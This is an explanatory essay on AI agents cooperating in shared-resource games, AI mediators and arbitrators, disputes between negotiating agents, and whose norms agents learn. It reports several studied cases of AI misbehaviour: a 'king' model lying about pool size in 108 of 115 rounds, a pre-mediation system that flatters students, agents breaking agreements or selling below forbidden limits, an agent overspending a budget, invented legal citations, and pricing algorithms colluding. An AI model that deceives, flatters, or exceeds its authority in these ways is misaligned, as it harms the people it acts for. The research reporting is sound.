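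Members of a real group also differ in power. Borah tested the effect of this by adding a "king" who moves last and may take everything that is left, a design based on an experiment in which the same kind of power damaged cooperation among people. GPT-5's survival rate fell from 100% to 0%, and its pools lasted fewer than four rounds on average, although GPT-4o's groups still always survived. When the king could also announce the size of the pool to the others, the announcement was false in 108 of 115 rounds. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made almost no difference to the two models that Borah checked, so the labels probably did not cause their behavior. How well an agent cooperates with equals is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave if it controlled the supply.

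The scores don't measure effects on people outside the group. In GovSim's river version, each unit of production pollutes 1% of the water, and the remaining clean water doubles each month. Factories that cooperate perfectly will pollute half of the river every month indefinitely and get full marks for sustainability, even if people downstream drink the water.

The stakes are also artificial for language models. In Rehm's lake, an agent that "starves" loses its place in a simulation, and a one-sentence note could make it volunteer to starve. An agent managing a village's supply would act for people who could be left without water and who may have told it never to give up their share. None of these experiments shows how such agents would bargain.

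Finally, every game begins with a fixed list of members and a resource that clearly belongs to them. Ostrom listed clear boundaries as a feature of lasting communities, but real groups often fight over those boundaries. Two villages may both claim the same lake, or a company may insist that its ten agents count as ten members. The group can't settle this by a vote, because it would first have to agree on who may vote.

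## Can an AI mediate a dispute between people?

Two villages that claim the same lake can ask an outsider to mediate or to arbitrate. AI systems now do parts of both jobs, though mostly in experiments. (In game theory, "mediator" has a different meaning: a device that players can let act on their behalf.)

### What a mediator does

Most of a mediator's work falls into five steps. With the two care home residents who want different television channels, the mediator first hears each of them out, often separately, because people admit more when their opponent is absent.

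The mediator then looks for the interests behind their positions, a distinction made famous by the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*. If the resident's position is "I want the quiz on", the interest behind it may be talking about the quiz with their daughter, who watches it too and phones afterwards.

Next, the mediator calms the residents, since people who feel attacked tend to attack back and stop listening. It then proposes trades. For example, if the other resident only wants the headlines, he might be happy with the first ten minutes of the news. Finally, the mediator leaves the decision to the residents.

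Mediators disagree about how much to propose. Some only ask questions until the parties think of a trade themselves, while others suggest complete terms. Suggesting terms is faster, but a tired or timid person can easily mistake a suggestion for a ruling.

### Trading a refund for a review

Both sides of a dispute can gain from a trade when they care about different things. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) uses a dispute over a basketball jersey that a buyer ordered for a sick nephew. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong jersey. The seller refuses a refund, believing the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other.

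Each side divides 100 points among four issues according to how much it cares about each. The table shows the buyer's points and the average points of the people who played the seller, rounded to whole numbers.

| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| The refund | 57 | 39 |
| The buyer's review of the seller | 14 | 30 |
| The seller's review of the buyer | 16 | 16 |
| An apology from the other side | 13 | 15 |

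Each side wants its own review to stay up and the other's to come down. A partial refund gives each side half of its refund points. An obvious compromise is a partial refund, with both reviews left up and no apologies. The buyer then gets 42.5 points (28.5 for the refund and 14 for the review), and the seller gets 35.5 (19.5 for the refund and 16 for the review).

Suppose the seller instead offers a full refund if the buyer removes the review. Both sides then do better than under the compromise. The buyer loses 14 points and gains 28.5, for a total of 57, and the seller loses 19.5 and gains 30, for a total of 46. If they also apologise to each other, the totals rise to 70 and 61, since each side gains points for receiving an apology and loses none for giving one.

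The points may understate how hard it is for real people to agree on the apology. In one of Hale and Gratch's disputes, the buyer and seller had agreed on a full refund for the returned jersey, but they argued over the apology and the seller's review, and the buyer walked away.

A mediator who can see both columns of the table will quickly find the trade. The seller can't, because she doesn't know how little the buyer cares about the review, and the buyer would lose leverage by admitting it.

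### An AI mediator against a novice

Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller in a dispute with a buyer, always played by OpenAI's GPT-4o. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, a person mediated 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. The human mediators were online workers, not trained professionals, and they read the same short instructions as the AI. Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its points.

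After every message, GPT-5 mini rated from 1 to 10 how much the conversation needed the mediator. If the rating was above 7, the larger model, GPT-5, wrote a message.

The AI mediator calmed the sellers slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in their messages averaged 0.24 just before the AI stepped in and 0.18 just after. The human mediators had no reliable effect. Sellers without a mediator did not calm down at the points where GPT-5 mini would have stepped in.

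This finding depends on how well another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotions. Hale and Gratch found that its scores correlated moderately with people's ratings for anger (0.58) but not for fear (0.03). Anger and fear contributed most to the result, so part of it depends on fear scores that didn't track people's ratings. The difference in anger between the conditions, taken alone, fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

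Calmer sellers did not clearly settle more often. Disputes ended without agreement 47.3% of the time with the AI mediator, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human mediator. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53).

The evidence on joint gains is a little stronger. The more the two sides' priorities differed, the better AI-mediated pairs did on combined points compared with pairs mediated by human novices, though this advantage was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). Hale and Gratch did not compare the AI with unmediated disputes on this measure, so the AI may have helped people find good trades, or the novices may have hindered them.

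Judging by the messages, the AI seems to have helped. It proposed a trade 38% of the times it could speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. It typically laid out two complete packages, such as a return for a full refund with the buyer paying for shipping, or a partial refund with both reviews updated. One human mediator, by contrast, told the parties that both would have to make some compromises. The AI's proposals are a plausible cause of higher joint gains, but Hale and Gratch did not test their effect separately.

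The mediators could see everyone's points, so they skipped the hardest part of the job, which is finding out what people want. In a real dispute, people have reason to exaggerate and may not be sure of their own priorities. When participants stated their priorities again after the dispute, the correlation with their first answers was only 0.58. The buyer was also a language model, so only one side of each dispute had real feelings to calm. The human mediators were online workers with half a page of instructions, and trained mediators would have been a much stronger comparison.

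### Finding out what people want

Many human mediators talk to each side privately before the first meeting, which is called pre-mediation. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped any substantial preparation of this kind in civil cases and 61% skipped it in family cases. They built a system to conduct pre-mediation, with four parts that all run on GPT-4o. One estimates the person's priorities and mood, another talks with them, a third checks each message before it goes out, and the last writes a report for the human mediator.

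In the first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two imaginary roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Each spent eight to ten minutes with either the AI system or a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 out of 5 with the system and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. The system inferred the students' preferences more accurately than the professionals did, with a typical error 36% smaller. Neither the system nor the professionals made students feel significantly better prepared to understand their roommates' point of view.

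The system agreed with students too much, affirming what they had said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the professionals. Students who talked to the system rated the three issues slightly more important afterward (by 0.20 points on average), while those who talked to a professional rated them less important (by 0.36). If a mediator keeps telling someone that her wish for silence after nine is reasonable, she may be less willing to trade it away.

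The part that checked messages rejected only 2.6% of them and missed this problem, because one kind remark is harmless but dozens together do harm. Bergen and Kraus then changed the instructions to make the system challenge vague answers and ask what the student would do if the roommates disagreed. In a second study with 22 students, affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Trust rose less than before, and the rise was no longer statistically significant, though the group was small. The change was meant to make students more flexible, but Bergen and Kraus do not report whether these students became more flexible.

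The studies show that a short talk with an AI can raise people's confidence about as much as a talk with a professional. None of the students went on to negotiate, so the studies don't show that talking to an AI leads to better agreements.

### Strangers online and groups of citizens

People don't hire mediators for arguments between strangers online, so a cheap automatic one might be useful there. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) collected 737 Reddit threads in which two users had been attacking each other. They had twelve language models assess where each argument had gone wrong and then write a message to calm it down.

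Another language model graded this work against criteria written for each thread. The average grades ran from 7.8 to 8.4 out of 10, too narrow a range to separate good mediators from poor ones. A small language model predicted how the real users, who never saw the messages, would have replied. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues found that these simulated users became less insulting but remained about as argumentative.

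They also compared the AI messages with interventions that people had written for a different set of conversations. The AI messages were longer and much harder to read, asked fewer questions, and addressed users as "you" less often. Avoiding "you" makes a message sound less accusing, but a furious person is unlikely to read a long, formal paragraph from a machine. People in a heated online argument also haven't asked for a mediator, and some would treat it as another provocation.

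The best-known AI system for finding agreement is the Habermas Machine, which works with groups who disagree about politics. *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, and a language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. According to Bergen and Kraus, a second model then ranks the drafts by predicting what each member would prefer. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new version.

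Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. The most successful statements respected the majority but included points from those who disagreed.

A preference of 56% to 44% is a modest lead. The members also communicated only with the AI, not with one another, so they could accept a statement without learning why anyone else held a different view. And endorsing a statement about public policy required no sacrifice from them, whereas the seller in the jersey dispute has to hand over money. The experiment is good evidence that AI can write a statement that a divided group will endorse, but much weaker evidence that it could settle a dispute in which someone has to give something up.

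### When the decision is binding

An arbitrator's decision binds both sides, so a bad one does more harm than a mediator's bad suggestion, which they can refuse. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, opened an AI arbitrator to the public. According to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the AAA trained the system on its own past construction awards and on examples labelled by experts. The system handles only two-party construction disputes argued entirely in documents, and both parties must agree to use it.

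*AI Arbitrator* describes the AAA's procedure. The parties submit their claims, evidence and legal arguments. The system summarises them, and the parties can correct the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary, and issues. The parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft, so if the AI reports a contract clause correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from it, only the human arbitrator can catch the error before the award is final.

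The AAA advertises decisions that arrive 20–25% sooner and cost at least 35% less. These figures began as projections from tests. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published in October 2025, before the launch, gave them as the result of "early testing". *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had still not produced an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports a more optimistic AAA estimate that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a saving of 40–50%, but none of these figures measures whether the decisions are right.

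Some lawyers expect human arbitrators to sign whatever the AI drafts. *The AI Arbitrator*, an opinion piece on the AAA's website, argues that arbitrators will be especially careful because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may be true of early cases, but it is weak evidence of how careful they will be after thousands of cases. The AAA could check by having some arbitrators write down a provisional decision before they see the draft, then counting how often they change it afterward. It could also plant errors in practice drafts and count how many the arbitrators catch.

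A Canadian case shows why the review matters. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award by a sole arbitrator who had used AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that AI had invented every legal citation in the award. According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, the court considered whether the arbitrator had followed the procedure the parties chose, and decided that such invented citations had undermined that procedure. It did not forbid arbitrators to use AI.

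An American court might have let the award stand, because US courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubts an invented citation would be enough to overturn an award. If he is right, the human arbitrator may be the last person able to correct an AI's mistake.

California has gone further than the Quebec court. On September 30, 2026, its governor signed a law that bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to the official summary in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith (2026) concluded from a January draft that arbitrations in California could not use the AAA's system. That system chooses which issues to analyse and writes the first version of the reasoning, which is hard to separate from the decision-making process, though the AAA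 could argue that its human arbitrator delegates nothing because they make every decision. California laws usually take effect in the January after the governor signs them, so the courts have yet to settle the point. Horton thinks a state's complete ban on AI in arbitration could also conflict with federal law.

### Who could lose from a settlement

A mediator can favour one side without deciding anything, by choosing which trades to suggest. Hale and Gratch warn that language models pick up human biases from their training text and may interpret a dispute between people of different cultures from a Western perspective. The AAA's system learned from past awards, so if past arbitrators tended to believe contractors over homeowners, it will probably favour contractors too. Money is another source of bias. An online shop that pays for the mediator may want it to please sellers, who bring the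 shop business every day.

Human mediators have biases as well, but an AI's are easier to find. Researchers can run the same dispute a thousand times, swap the parties' names or nationalities, and count how often the suggestions change. Neither Hale and Gratch nor Bergen and Kraus ran this test. Anyone who uses such a system on real disputes should run it first, because a bias in one widely used model would affect all its cases in the same direction.

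Secrets are hard for an AI mediator to protect. People tell mediators things they would never tell an opponent, and an AI mediator may leave a written record of them with the company that runs it. Contracts and strict rules about deleting records can deal with much of this, but the mediator's suggestions can also reveal secrets. If it proposes that a seller give a full refund in exchange for the buyer removing a bad review, the buyer can guess that the seller badly wants the review gone, and ask for more. Human mediators have the same problem, and a careful one asks each side what she may pass on. An AI mediator could do the same, though it would then miss some possible trades.

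Another concern is pressure to settle. In the jersey experiment, walking away scored zero for both sides and cost them their bonus. But a real seller who walks away keeps the money, and her own review stays up. By the average seller's priorities, that is worth 39 + 16 = 55 points. Trading a full refund for the buyer's review beats the obvious compromise but gives her only 46, so she would do better to walk away unless the buyer can take the matter further. If both sides also apologize, she gets 61, which makes the deal worth taking.

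A mediator that counts any agreement as a success would have no incentive to look for a better deal. Hale and Gratch's AI had no significant effect on how often people walked away, so there is no sign that it pushed them into agreements. Still, designers should have a mediator compare every proposal with what each side would have without a deal, and they should judge the mediator by how the parties feel some months later.

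Inequality between the parties can make a bad deal look good. Suppose a landlord owes a former tenant her $1,000 deposit. She needs money this week and he can wait a year, so she accepts $600 today and loses $400 that belongs to her. A mediator given only their priorities would rate the deal as good for both, because she values speed and he values money.

AI could help her, since her position is weak largely because the alternative is slow and expensive. If an arbitrator could order the landlord, at low cost, to pay in full within two weeks, she would have much less reason to take $600. This is the best argument for the AAA's experiment, and the opinion piece on its website makes a version of it for small cases in crowded courts.

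The same technology can also help the stronger side. The AAA sells the Resolution Simulator, a tool that runs on its AI arbitrator and shows one party how an arbitrator might analyse its case before it files a claim. A company with hundreds of similar disputes could use the tool to learn which arguments work, while a person with one dispute probably wouldn't use it. The AAA expects its system to expand into employment cases eventually, and Bloomberg Government notes that lawyers who represent workers already think employment arbitration favours employers.

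Even a settlement between equals can be unjust. If the seller did send the wrong jersey, she owes the buyer a refund, and he should not have to delete an honest review to get it. Deleting the review also deprives future customers of a warning, and they had no say in the settlement. The points in the table don't include any of this, so a mediator can raise both totals and still make the world slightly worse.

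Parties can also accept an outcome while still doubting it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, simulated more than 14,000 mediations based on 330 real civil disputes in China. They measured separately whether the parties accepted the outcome, how satisfied they were, how far they had converged on the main issues, and how likely they were to go to court anyway. One pattern they report is "surface-level consensus", in which parties say they agree but don't really. The disputants were language models, so the study doesn't show how often real people do this, but studies with real people could use the same separate measures.

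Defenders of mediation can reply that its purpose is to give people control over the outcome, not to guarantee justice, and that anyone who wants a ruling can go to court. That is a fair reply when the parties can afford court and the agreement affects nobody else. Otherwise, a mediator should say plainly that one side may be giving up a legal right, and should decline to help with a deal that harms outsiders. Mediation is also difficult when the parties hold different norms, because they may disagree about what counts as a wrong.

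People also need to know that the mediator is an AI before they can consent to it. Hale and Gratch told their sellers only after the dispute which of the other participants had been AI. Bergen and Kraus instructed their system not to say in its introduction that it was an AI, but to admit it if asked. Both choices make sense in an experiment, but they leave open whether people would calm down or confide as readily if they knew that no person was listening. An experiment could test this by telling half of the participants at the start that they were dealing with an AI.

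Consent matters more when an award will be binding. Two construction firms with lawyers can weigh the risk of using the AAA's system, and the lack of awards by March 2026 suggests that most such firms chose not to use it. But parties can also agree in advance through a contract clause. If such clauses spread to ordinary purchases, a customer who ticks a box to buy a jersey will probably accept an AI arbitrator without having read the terms.

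## How can disputes between AI agents be settled?

Shoppers and shops may soon both leave their buying and selling to AI agents. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes how this can go wrong. A buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the buyer's agent bargained the price down from about $1,000 to $900 and bought it, $400 over budget. If the buyer refuses to pay, the seller has a grievance too, because the seller saw an ordinary sale.

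### What is different about these disputes

Neither the buyer nor the seller of the phone took part in the conversation, so neither can explain what was meant. The evidence is in logs that two different companies may hold. It is also unclear who should pay. An agent owns nothing, so the $400 has to come from the buyer, the seller, the company that made the model, or the one that built a shopping app around it.

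In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) borrows the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's rule that whoever authorizes a representative to make an agreement is bound by it. This rule settles disputes in which the agent clearly had authority, but the phone dispute is about whether the agent was authorized to spend $900, and the seller couldn't see its instructions.

Agents also act too fast for people to step in. In 2011, as Baronchelli recounts, two booksellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other on Amazon until a biology textbook cost more than $23 million. There could also be too many disputes for human judges to handle. If agents made 10 million deals a day and one in a thousand led to a complaint, judges who needed an hour per case would have to work 10,000 hours a day, the full-time work of 1,250 people.

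Many of these agents will be copies of the same few models. If the buyer's agent misreads a delivery clause, the seller's agent may misread it the same way, and so may an AI judge running on the same model. One flaw could produce thousands of identical disputes in a day.

### Letting a program act for both sides

In game theory, a mediator is a party that acts for any agent that lets it. It can prevent some conflicts, so that nobody has to judge them. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea. Suppose two delivery companies share a loading dock, and each can keep to its booked slots or send its vans early. If both keep to their slots, each gains 3. If both come early, they get in each other's way and each gains 1. If only one comes early, it gains 5 and the other gains 0.

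This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by coming early, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both come early and get 1 each.

Now suppose a scheduling program can control the vans of any company that delegates to it. If both companies delegate, the program keeps both companies' vans to their slots. If only one does, it sends that company's vans early. The table shows the first company's gain, then the second's.

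| | Second keeps to slots | Second comes early | Second delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First keeps to slots | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| First comes early | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| First delegates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both companies delegate, each gains 3. A company that pulls out gets at most 1, because the program then sends the other's vans early. Neither has a reason to pull out, so delegating is an equilibrium. Delegating is also safe, since a company never gains less by it than by coming early. The old outcome is still possible, though, because if neither company delegates, neither gains anything by being the first to do so.

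### What learned mediators have achieved

Nobody can write such a table for most real conflicts, so Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had a mediator learn its rule by trial and error while the agents learned whether to use it. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents without a mediator almost never cooperated. With one, they delegated their decisions to it about 96% of the time, and when both did, it cooperated for each of them about 98% of the time.

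Larger groups have a problem with free riders. Suppose three agents can each pay one unit into a fund, which doubles and is then divided equally. If all three pay, each gains 1. A mediator that maximises the delegators' total gain pays in for them whenever at least two agents delegate. The third agent then does better by staying out, because it gains 4/3 from the other two payments instead of 1.

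Ivanov and colleagues added two conditions to the mediator's training. An agent that delegates should do at least as well as it would by staying out, and an agent that stays out should do no better than it would by delegating. Under these conditions, the mediator's best rule is to contribute for a pair only 75% of the time, which lowers the outsider's expected gain to exactly 1. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time. In groups of 10 and 25, mediators trained with the conditions achieved more than 80% of the possible gain, compared with about 1% without them.

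Deterring free riders also hurts the delegators. When one agent stays out, the other two expect 0.25 each instead of 0.33. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) gives a more extreme example, in which agents choose restaurants and a mediator punishes an outsider by sending every delegator to crowd the outsider's restaurant. The paper proposes a mediator that makes only changes that leave no delegator worse off, which presumably weakens the threat that brings free riders in.

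A mediator can also be stable and very lopsided. In another of Ivanov and colleagues' games, two agents get 1 each if both defect and 2 each if both cooperate, but the second can also sacrifice its own payoff, getting 0 while the first gets 5. A mediator that only maximised the total usually chose the sacrifice, so the second agent refused to delegate. With the extra conditions, the mediator chose cooperation 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40%, and both agents nearly always delegated. On average that gives the first agent about 3.2 and the second about 1.2. Ivanov and colleagues call their mediators fair because no agent gets less on average by delegating than it would get alone. That is a weak sense of fairness, since over nine-tenths of the gain here goes to the first agent.

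Longer commitments raise the agents' total earnings but can also leave one agent worse off. In a game with two rounds, cooperating in the first round costs one agent 1 and earns the other 4, and cooperating in the second earns both 2. When agents could decide round by round, the agent facing the cost stayed out of the first round, so each earned 2. When they had to decide once for both rounds, both delegated. The total rose from 4 to 7, but the earnings of the agent that bore the cost fell from 2 to 1.

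### What the mediator needs from the agents

The companies at the dock have to hand over real control of their vans, because a company that could delegate and then secretly send a van early would gain by doing so. They also have to trust the program. Suppose there is a chance q that it holds back a company's vans while the rival's come early, which leaves that company with 0. If the company is sure that its rival will delegate, delegating is worth 3(1 − q), which is more than 1 as long as q is below two-thirds. If it sees only a 10% chance that the rival will delegate, and otherwise expects early vans, delegating is worth 1.2(1 − q), and q must be below one-sixth. So a new mediator that few agents use has to be much more trustworthy than an established one.

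Cryptography may reduce the need for trust. *Computer Science and Game Theory*, a survey, gives conditions under which agents can replace a trusted mediator by exchanging messages. Seven agents are enough if one may cheat for gain and another may behave in any way. With cryptography and a reliable register of the agents' keys, three agents can come arbitrarily close to the same result. But these results apply to mediators that only pass messages, and the dock's mediator must control vans.

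Ivanov and colleagues' mediators also had access to every agent's rewards during training, but companies would have reasons to hide or misstate theirs. The agents were simple learners in small games, so the results show that the idea can work but provide little evidence about language models that bargain over contracts.

### Agreements that fall apart

Agents that keep control of their own actions have to reach agreements and then honour them. In Yao and colleagues' resource-sharing game, both agents earn nothing if they order too much. Talking first raised pairs' share of the best joint reward from 18.0% to 63.2% when their goals clashed most.

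Even so, orders exceeded the supply in 15.7% of rounds, although every model could find the best plan by itself when it had all the facts. Yao and colleagues had an AI judge read the transcripts, and it found a broken agreement in 41.7% of these failures, or about 6.5% of all rounds. Sometimes an agent proposed a split, the other accepted, and the first then worked out a new order without referring to its own offer. In others, an agent noticed an option with a higher reward for itself and took it. The judge agreed only moderately with human readers, so the percentages for broken agreements are rough.

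The other side loses just as much whether an agent forgets an agreement or breaks it deliberately, though a court might treat the two differently. When the researchers showed one pair of models both sides' projects in advance, the share of rounds with a broken agreement fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. A more promising remedy is for ordinary software to record the agreed quantities and reject any order that exceeds them. Yao and colleagues recommend support of this general kind but did not test it.

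Their results also suggest that two copies of the same model may do worse together than two different models. When goals clashed most, pairs of GPT-5 mini achieved 68.2% of the best joint reward and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 63.7%, compared with 79.8% for mixed pairs. The advantage of mixed pairs shrank when goals were compatible. The researchers did not test the companies' strongest models.

When a pair's orders exceeded the supply, the pair recovered and earned something in the next round 83.3% of the time. Strangers who make a single purchase don't have a next round in which to recover.

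### When one side has the stronger model

An agent can also keep its word and still leave its user with a bad deal. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, running 15,000 negotiations in which five models bought from and sold to one another. The buyer had a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum. The seller named a price, and the two then took turns making offers for up to ten rounds.

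The table shows the average share of the available gain that each model won when it made a deal. For example, if a buyer would pay up to $100 and a seller would accept as little as $60, the gain is $40, and a price of $90 gives the seller 75% of it.

| | As buyer (%) | As seller (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1 | 57.7 |
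| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 57.6 |

Sellers did better partly because they named the first price. Buyers' share of the gain ranged from 11.6%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3, to 61.8%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3. In the $40 example, Gemini 2.5 Flash would pay about $95 and o3 about $75 for the same thing.

For a third of the products, no price suited both sides, so the right result was no deal. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, although their prompts forbade it. A few lines of ordinary code could prevent this by comparing each price with the user's limit before the agent commits. The same check would have stopped the $900 phone deal.

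As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, won the smallest share and reached agreement least often (86.4% of the time, compared with 98.0% for o3). But aggressive agents also fell short in a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan reports that many entrants built such agents because they expected them to win, and they didn't. The two findings are compatible because an agent can demand a lot at first and still compromise. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, then made larger concessions than any other model.

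These five models date from 2025, so their ranking is out of date. General ability also may not be the best guide to who wins. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of 9,840 negotiations between buyers and sellers in a supply chain, found that the company behind a model was a better predictor of who gained than the model's capability. The level of patience set in the prompt mattered even more. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which agents traded books on behalf of employees, found instead that the model mattered more than the instructions. The two studies tested different instructions, so a user with a weaker model might still gain by adjusting its patience. The best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

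People may not notice when their AI agent gets them a worse deal. In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes four parallel markets, two of which mixed a stronger model with a weaker one. According to Baronchelli, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. Yet people with the weaker agent rated the fairness of their deals almost exactly the same as people with the stronger agent did.

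A complaints procedure is little use to people who don't know they have anything to complain about. With AI agents, a platform can check for such cases by rerunning a sample of negotiations with equally strong models on both sides and seeing how much the prices change, which is impossible with human negotiators.

Instead of haggling, both agents could report their limits to a neutral program that sets the price halfway between them, which is $80 in the $40 example. But a buyer who claims a limit of $80 would pay only $70. If the seller also exaggerates and claims a minimum of $85, the program finds no possible deal, although both sides would have gained from one. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, any procedure that is voluntary, needs no outside money and gives both sides a reason to be honest must still miss some worthwhile trades.

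### Who could rule on the $900 phone?

The contract could include its own remedy. A payment service might hold the $900 for a day and return it if the buyer objects, or a seller might leave a deposit that it loses if the phone never arrives. If cheating would gain the seller $20 and software catches half of all cheating, a deposit of more than $40 makes cheating unprofitable on average. This works when software can check the facts, such as a delivery date, but works badly when somebody has to judge whether a phone is "in good condition". The software will also enforce a badly written clause exactly as written.

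The platform where the agents met is well placed to handle small disputes because it has the logs, may hold the money and can suspend an agent within seconds. But it is not neutral. It may earn its fees from sellers, and if it also supplied the agent that overspent, it would be judging its own product.

A separate tribunal would be more independent, and AI arbitrators like those now offered for construction cases might make it fast enough. Both sides would have to accept it before any dispute arose, and the platforms would have to hand over their logs. The tribunal should avoid using the same model as either party's agent, because copies of a model share its mistakes.

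An ordinary court can compel people who never agreed to its authority, and courts have long experience with human agents who exceed their instructions. In many legal systems, an employer must honour a deal its agent made if the employer gave the other side good reason to think the agent had authority. A court that applied this rule to software might make the buyer pay the $900 and leave them to recover $400 from whoever supplied the agent. Few people would go to court over $400, but one ruling could guide thousands of similar cases.

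Disputes that cross platforms are harder to settle. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Suppose the buyer's platform lets users cancel any purchase above their stated budget, while the seller's treats every accepted offer as final. Each rule is reasonable, but the buyer could cancel the phone purchase under the first and not under the second.

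This outcome is not inevitable. Rival banks already handle disputed card payments under the card networks' common rules, which can return a buyer's money even when the seller uses a different bank. Those rules were developed for problems such as stolen cards and missing goods, and they apply less easily to a purchase by the buyer's own agent. But platforms that profit from trading with one another have a reason to agree on similar rules. They could refuse to deal with agents from any platform that ignores the rulings, much as the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model boycott a cheating seller. The threat would be weakest against the largest platform, because the others would lose the most by boycotting it.

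Some harms have no obvious defendant, as in the simulated markets Baronchelli describes, where pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating. A customer who overpays in such a market can't point to a broken agreement, because none existed, and every agent may have acted within its authority. Drawing on financial markets, Baronchelli proposes giving different institutions different powers. For example, a platform could halt trading within seconds, a regulator could investigate over months, and a court could award compensation.

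The regulator would need logs from every platform. In an experiment by Baronchelli and colleagues, groups of language-model agents developed a strong preference for one name over another, even when no agent showed that preference by itself. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed it.

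## Whose norms should an agent learn?

It is clear whose reactions a care robot should learn from, because the residents all live in one building. On a large internet forum it is much less clear. Some AI moderators, for example, ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. Suppose a forum has 10,000 users, and 300 of them belong to a minority whose members use an old insult as a term of affection. If 5% of the other 9,700 users report one of these posts, the moderator receives 485 reports, more than the number of approvals it would receive if all 300 members of the minority approved of the post. The moderator will learn that the word is unacceptable. That may be true of the forum as a whole, but the people in the conversation accept the word among themselves.

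Suppose somebody in an office has to take the minutes at meetings. Colleagues usually ask a woman, and they grumble when a woman refuses but not when a man does. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that women volunteer for unrewarding tasks more often than men, are asked to do them more often, and say yes more often. An AI assistant that assigns such tasks could learn this custom perfectly and would then discriminate against women.

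These cases raise four separate questions:

- Who belongs to the community? Both the whole forum and the 300 members of the minority could count as one.
- Whose conduct is evidence of its norms? Colleagues who grumble leave plenty of evidence, while a woman who resents the custom and says nothing leaves none.
- Which group prevails when people belong to several? The office workers are also citizens of a country with its own laws.
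- When should an agent refuse to follow a norm? The custom about minutes would be unfair even if everybody in the office enforced it.

It also matters whether an agent learns descriptive norms, which a community in fact enforces, or endorsed norms, which its members would approve of on reflection. Suppose 14 of the 20 people in the office privately think that everyone should take turns with the minutes, but each believes that the others like the custom. All 20 go along with it, and some frown at refusals in order to fit in. An agent that watches them will see unanimous support for the custom, but a secret ballot would show that most want to drop it. Leibo and colleagues mention a more serious case, in which a habit of avoiding politics hides how unpopular an authoritarian government is.

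### Learning from what people do

The simplest answer is that an agent should learn the norms people enforce around it. Leibo and colleagues defend this approach most fully in their theory of appropriateness. They argue that people mostly act by asking what is appropriate for someone like them in the situation, and that among strangers a customary pattern of approval and disapproval determines the answer. Some norms are explicit, such as laws and proverbs. Nobody can state implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, precisely enough for a rulebook, so an agent can learn them only from how people react.

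Appropriate behavior also varies with the setting. A comedy-writing assistant may swear, but a kindergarten teacher's assistant may not, so Leibo and colleagues think a single standard for every AI system would be too bland for most uses. They propose that communities and app developers teach their own norms to copies of a shared base model. The company behind the base model would remain responsible for basic safety, ethics and law.

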